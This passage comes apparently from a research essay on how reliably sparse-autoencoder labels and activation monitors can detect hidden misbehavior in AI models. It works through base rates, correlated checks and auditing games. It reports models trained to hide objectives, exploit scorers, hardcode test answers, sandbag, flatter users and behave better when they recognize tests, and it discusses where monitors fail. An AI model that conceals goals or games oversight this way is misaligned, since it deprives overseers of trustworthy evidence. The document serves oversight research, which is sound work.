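The improvement can also be very small. The same post acknowledges that if only 1 percent of models are aligned, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, a passing model has only a 2 percent chance of being aligned. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that there is no clear line between tests used for training and tests held back, because almost everything in a training objective is related to alignment in some way. It argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve, and that what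 a developer can still measure depends on what they leave out of training. For labels, a developer could train with one dictionary's features, if at all, and keep a different dictionary, a different labeler and a private set of test passages for the final check.

### Why averages hide the labels that matter

SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, scores labels by a form of detection. The score is the share of new passages for which a judge model correctly predicts whether the feature fires (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025).

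Suppose a million labels have an average score of 0.8. If the 100 labels that an overseer most needed were worthless and scored 0 instead of 0.8, the average would fall by only 0.00008, far too little to notice.

Checking a random sample of labels isn't enough to show that an overseer can rely on them. If 1 percent of labels were badly wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no bad ones about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so a clean sample could still leave as many as 10,000 bad labels in a million. The overseer needs to know how accurate the labels are for the features involved in dangerous behavior, and nobody knows in advance which features those are. The best available substitute is probably to plant known behaviors in test models and measure how often the labels lead someone to them.

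In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes that it spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations from few features, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. The team learned more from concrete tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better because they were easier to interpret, but they generally did not.

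### Searching a million labels

Suppose a model has 1,000,000 features, of which 100 are of real concern. An automated search through the labels finds 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest:

- concerning features flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- harmless features flagged: 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000
- share of flags that are right: 90 / 1,090 ≈ 8 percent

Even with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, about 92 percent of the flags are wrong, because harmless features outnumber concerning ones by 10,000 to 1. A person could still check all 1,090 flags in about 180 hours, at ten minutes each. A false alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about 10,000 flags, less than 1 percent of them right, and checking them would take most of a working year. At either rate, 10 concerning features are not flagged.

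Monitors that read text give some idea of what error rates are realistic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, ten times the rate in the example, the system flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. A monitor with this error rate can be very useful, since the system has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

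Weaker monitors can be much worse. In one experiment in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a small AI agent did 275 tasks honestly and tried to exploit a flaw in 4 others. These counts exclude nine tasks in which it padded its work. One version of an 8-billion-parameter monitor flagged 39 of the 113 honest successes and 77 of the 162 honest failures. Even if it also caught all four exploits, only 4 of its 120 flags would be correct. A more capable monitor in the study was better at telling cheating from honest failure.

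Whether 8 percent is good enough depends on what mistakes cost. Munigety gives a customer-service example in which a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm costs $0.42. Flagging then saves money if more than about 1 flag in 120 is right, so 8 percent would be excellent. It would be far too low for deciding whether to withdraw a model, where a false alarm might cost millions.

### Two checks are better than one only if they fail differently

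An overseer might add a second check that also misses 10 percent of concerning features. If the two make their mistakes independently, they both miss a feature only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10 percent and the second check adds nothing. For cases in between, where m is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses:

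chance that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 percent. Half of the apparent benefit has gone.

The overseer also has to decide whether a flag from one check is enough or both checks must flag a feature. The table shows the results of each rule for the million features, on the assumption that the checks' false alarms are as strongly correlated as their misses.

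| Rule | Correlation | Concerning features found | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | – | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Either check flags | 0 | 99 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Either check flags | 0.5 | 94.5 | 1,500 | 6% |
| Both checks flag | 0 | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| Both checks flag | 0.5 | 85.5 | 500 | 15% |

Requiring both checks to agree leaves one false flag per million features if their errors are independent, but 500 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, an overseer who assumed independence would think that nearly every remaining flag was right, when only about one in seven was.

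Two checks that both read labels are unlikely to be completely independent. They may use the same corpus and dictionary, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. If the SAE has no feature for a behavior, every check that relies on its labels will miss that behavior. A second check that works differently, such as questioning the model or examining its training data, should reduce the overlap in what they miss more than a second labeler would. Researchers can measure this overlap by planting behaviors and counting how many both checks miss, though at a joint miss rate of 1 percent they would need hundreds of planted cases for a reliable estimate.

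### Auditing games

Auditing games come closest to testing the whole process. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known game. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored it and to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams discovered the objective.

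Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because the players can't take part again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Some versions learned the behavior from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the versions not to admit to their hidden behavior.

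The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts. One of these tools had the first model continue raw text outside the chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0 percent.

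Tools that read or changed the model's internals did worse than this. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had milder training against confessing, the five internal tools averaged 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. On models with stricter training against confessing, they averaged nearly 4 points below chat alone. SAEs helped little on any group as a whole.

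Even so, SAEs made a large difference in one case. A group of models was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test answers. The SAE correctly showed a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the behavior.

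A tool can provide relevant evidence and still not help, because the agent uses the tool too little, follows false leads or fails to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. An overseer therefore needs more than accurate labels. The gap may shrink with better agents, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study appeared. In the study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents that used natural language autoencoders did better than those with other interpretability tools but still failed in most attempts.

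Overseers still have reason to examine a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game in which investigators who could see only the models' outputs failed to identify those that deliberately scored low on tests of ability. How useful a tool is also depends on the behavior being investigated. Access to transcripts from an automated testing program slightly lowered the agent's overall success rate, but with them the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. On models that secretly prioritized animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 using chat alone.

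The success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model, because all 56 models had a behavior to find and the agent wasn't penalized for wrong guesses. The behaviors also came from narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave readable traces. A problem that developed over long and varied training might be harder to find.

None of these models was trained against the labels, which is the most important gap in the evidence on gaming. Training against confessing rewarded the models for what they said, not for how a labeler would describe their features. A direct test would train a research model against one of several detection methods, then measure how much of the bad behavior remains and how much worse the other methods become at finding it. An overseer would have good reason to keep some methods in reserve if the others still worked, but having several would be much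 less reassuring if they all got worse together. AuditBench's public models and tools would make this experiment fairly easy to set up.

### What each use demands

**Generating hypotheses** demands the least of a label, which only has to be right often enough to make investigation worthwhile, because the investigator confirms the idea by other means. The DeepMind team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things researchers did not expect, and the case of the models skeptical of regulation is an example. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to persuade outsiders by itself. But it could help people understand why an action is so bad, and it could change what those who believe it choose to work on. An overseer who finds a suspicious label should therefore use it to look for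 behavior that others can see.

**Raising an alarm** is harder, because an alarm has to work on real inputs without a person choosing each one. The overseer needs to know its miss rate and false alarm rate in actual use, and needs to retest both after every round of training. The alarm should also beat simpler alternatives at the same number of false alarms. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) made this comparison for monitors that read a model's internals to detect harmful requests. The alternative was just to see whether the model refused. The study set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused, and calculated:

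gain = (share answered × share of those caught) − (share refused × share of those missed)

Suppose the model refuses 80 percent of harmful requests and answers 20 percent. If the monitor catches 30 percent of the answered ones but misses 10 percent of the refused ones, the gain is 0.06 − 0.08, or −0.02, so the monitor catches slightly fewer harmful requests than refusals do. In the actual comparison, the monitors had no advantage over refusals. Refusals don't help against a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, so a label-based alarm for deception would have to beat a different baseline, probably a monitor that reads the model's outputs.

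**Certifying safety** demands the most because it means claiming that nothing is wrong. If a search has a 90 percent chance of finding each of 100 concerning features, independently, the chance of finding all of them is about 0.003 percent. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require a detection rate of about 99.9 percent for each feature. An overseer may not need to find them all, since one dangerous behavior probably involves several features, and finding any of them could prompt an investigation. But a certificate would also have to cover whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, features that never fired on the corpus, and effects that appear only when features act together. It would have to meet every requirement in the table, even for a model whose training had put pressure on its labels, and published labels are far from that standard.

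Evidence from a model's internals can already show that a reassuring result is wrong. The DeepMind team describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior and found a rate of 0 percent, but the model had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. To do this, they needed only one direction with an effect they could measure, not a complete account of the model.

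Current practice falls mostly between the first two uses. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. The probes don't depend on written labels, but they have the same base-rate problem. Later layers can remove the first layer's false alarms, but they can't recover cases it missed. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which is one way to estimate how much it misses.

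Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks toward work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey added that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that read a model's activations had become more urgent. The evidence on labels and verbalizers supports using such monitors as an additional alarm, but not as the only one.

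However, the other safeguards may be getting weaker. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that the limits of many new ones are poorly understood. Developers may therefore come to depend on internal monitors because the alternatives have become worse, before anyone has shown that the monitors meet the requirements.
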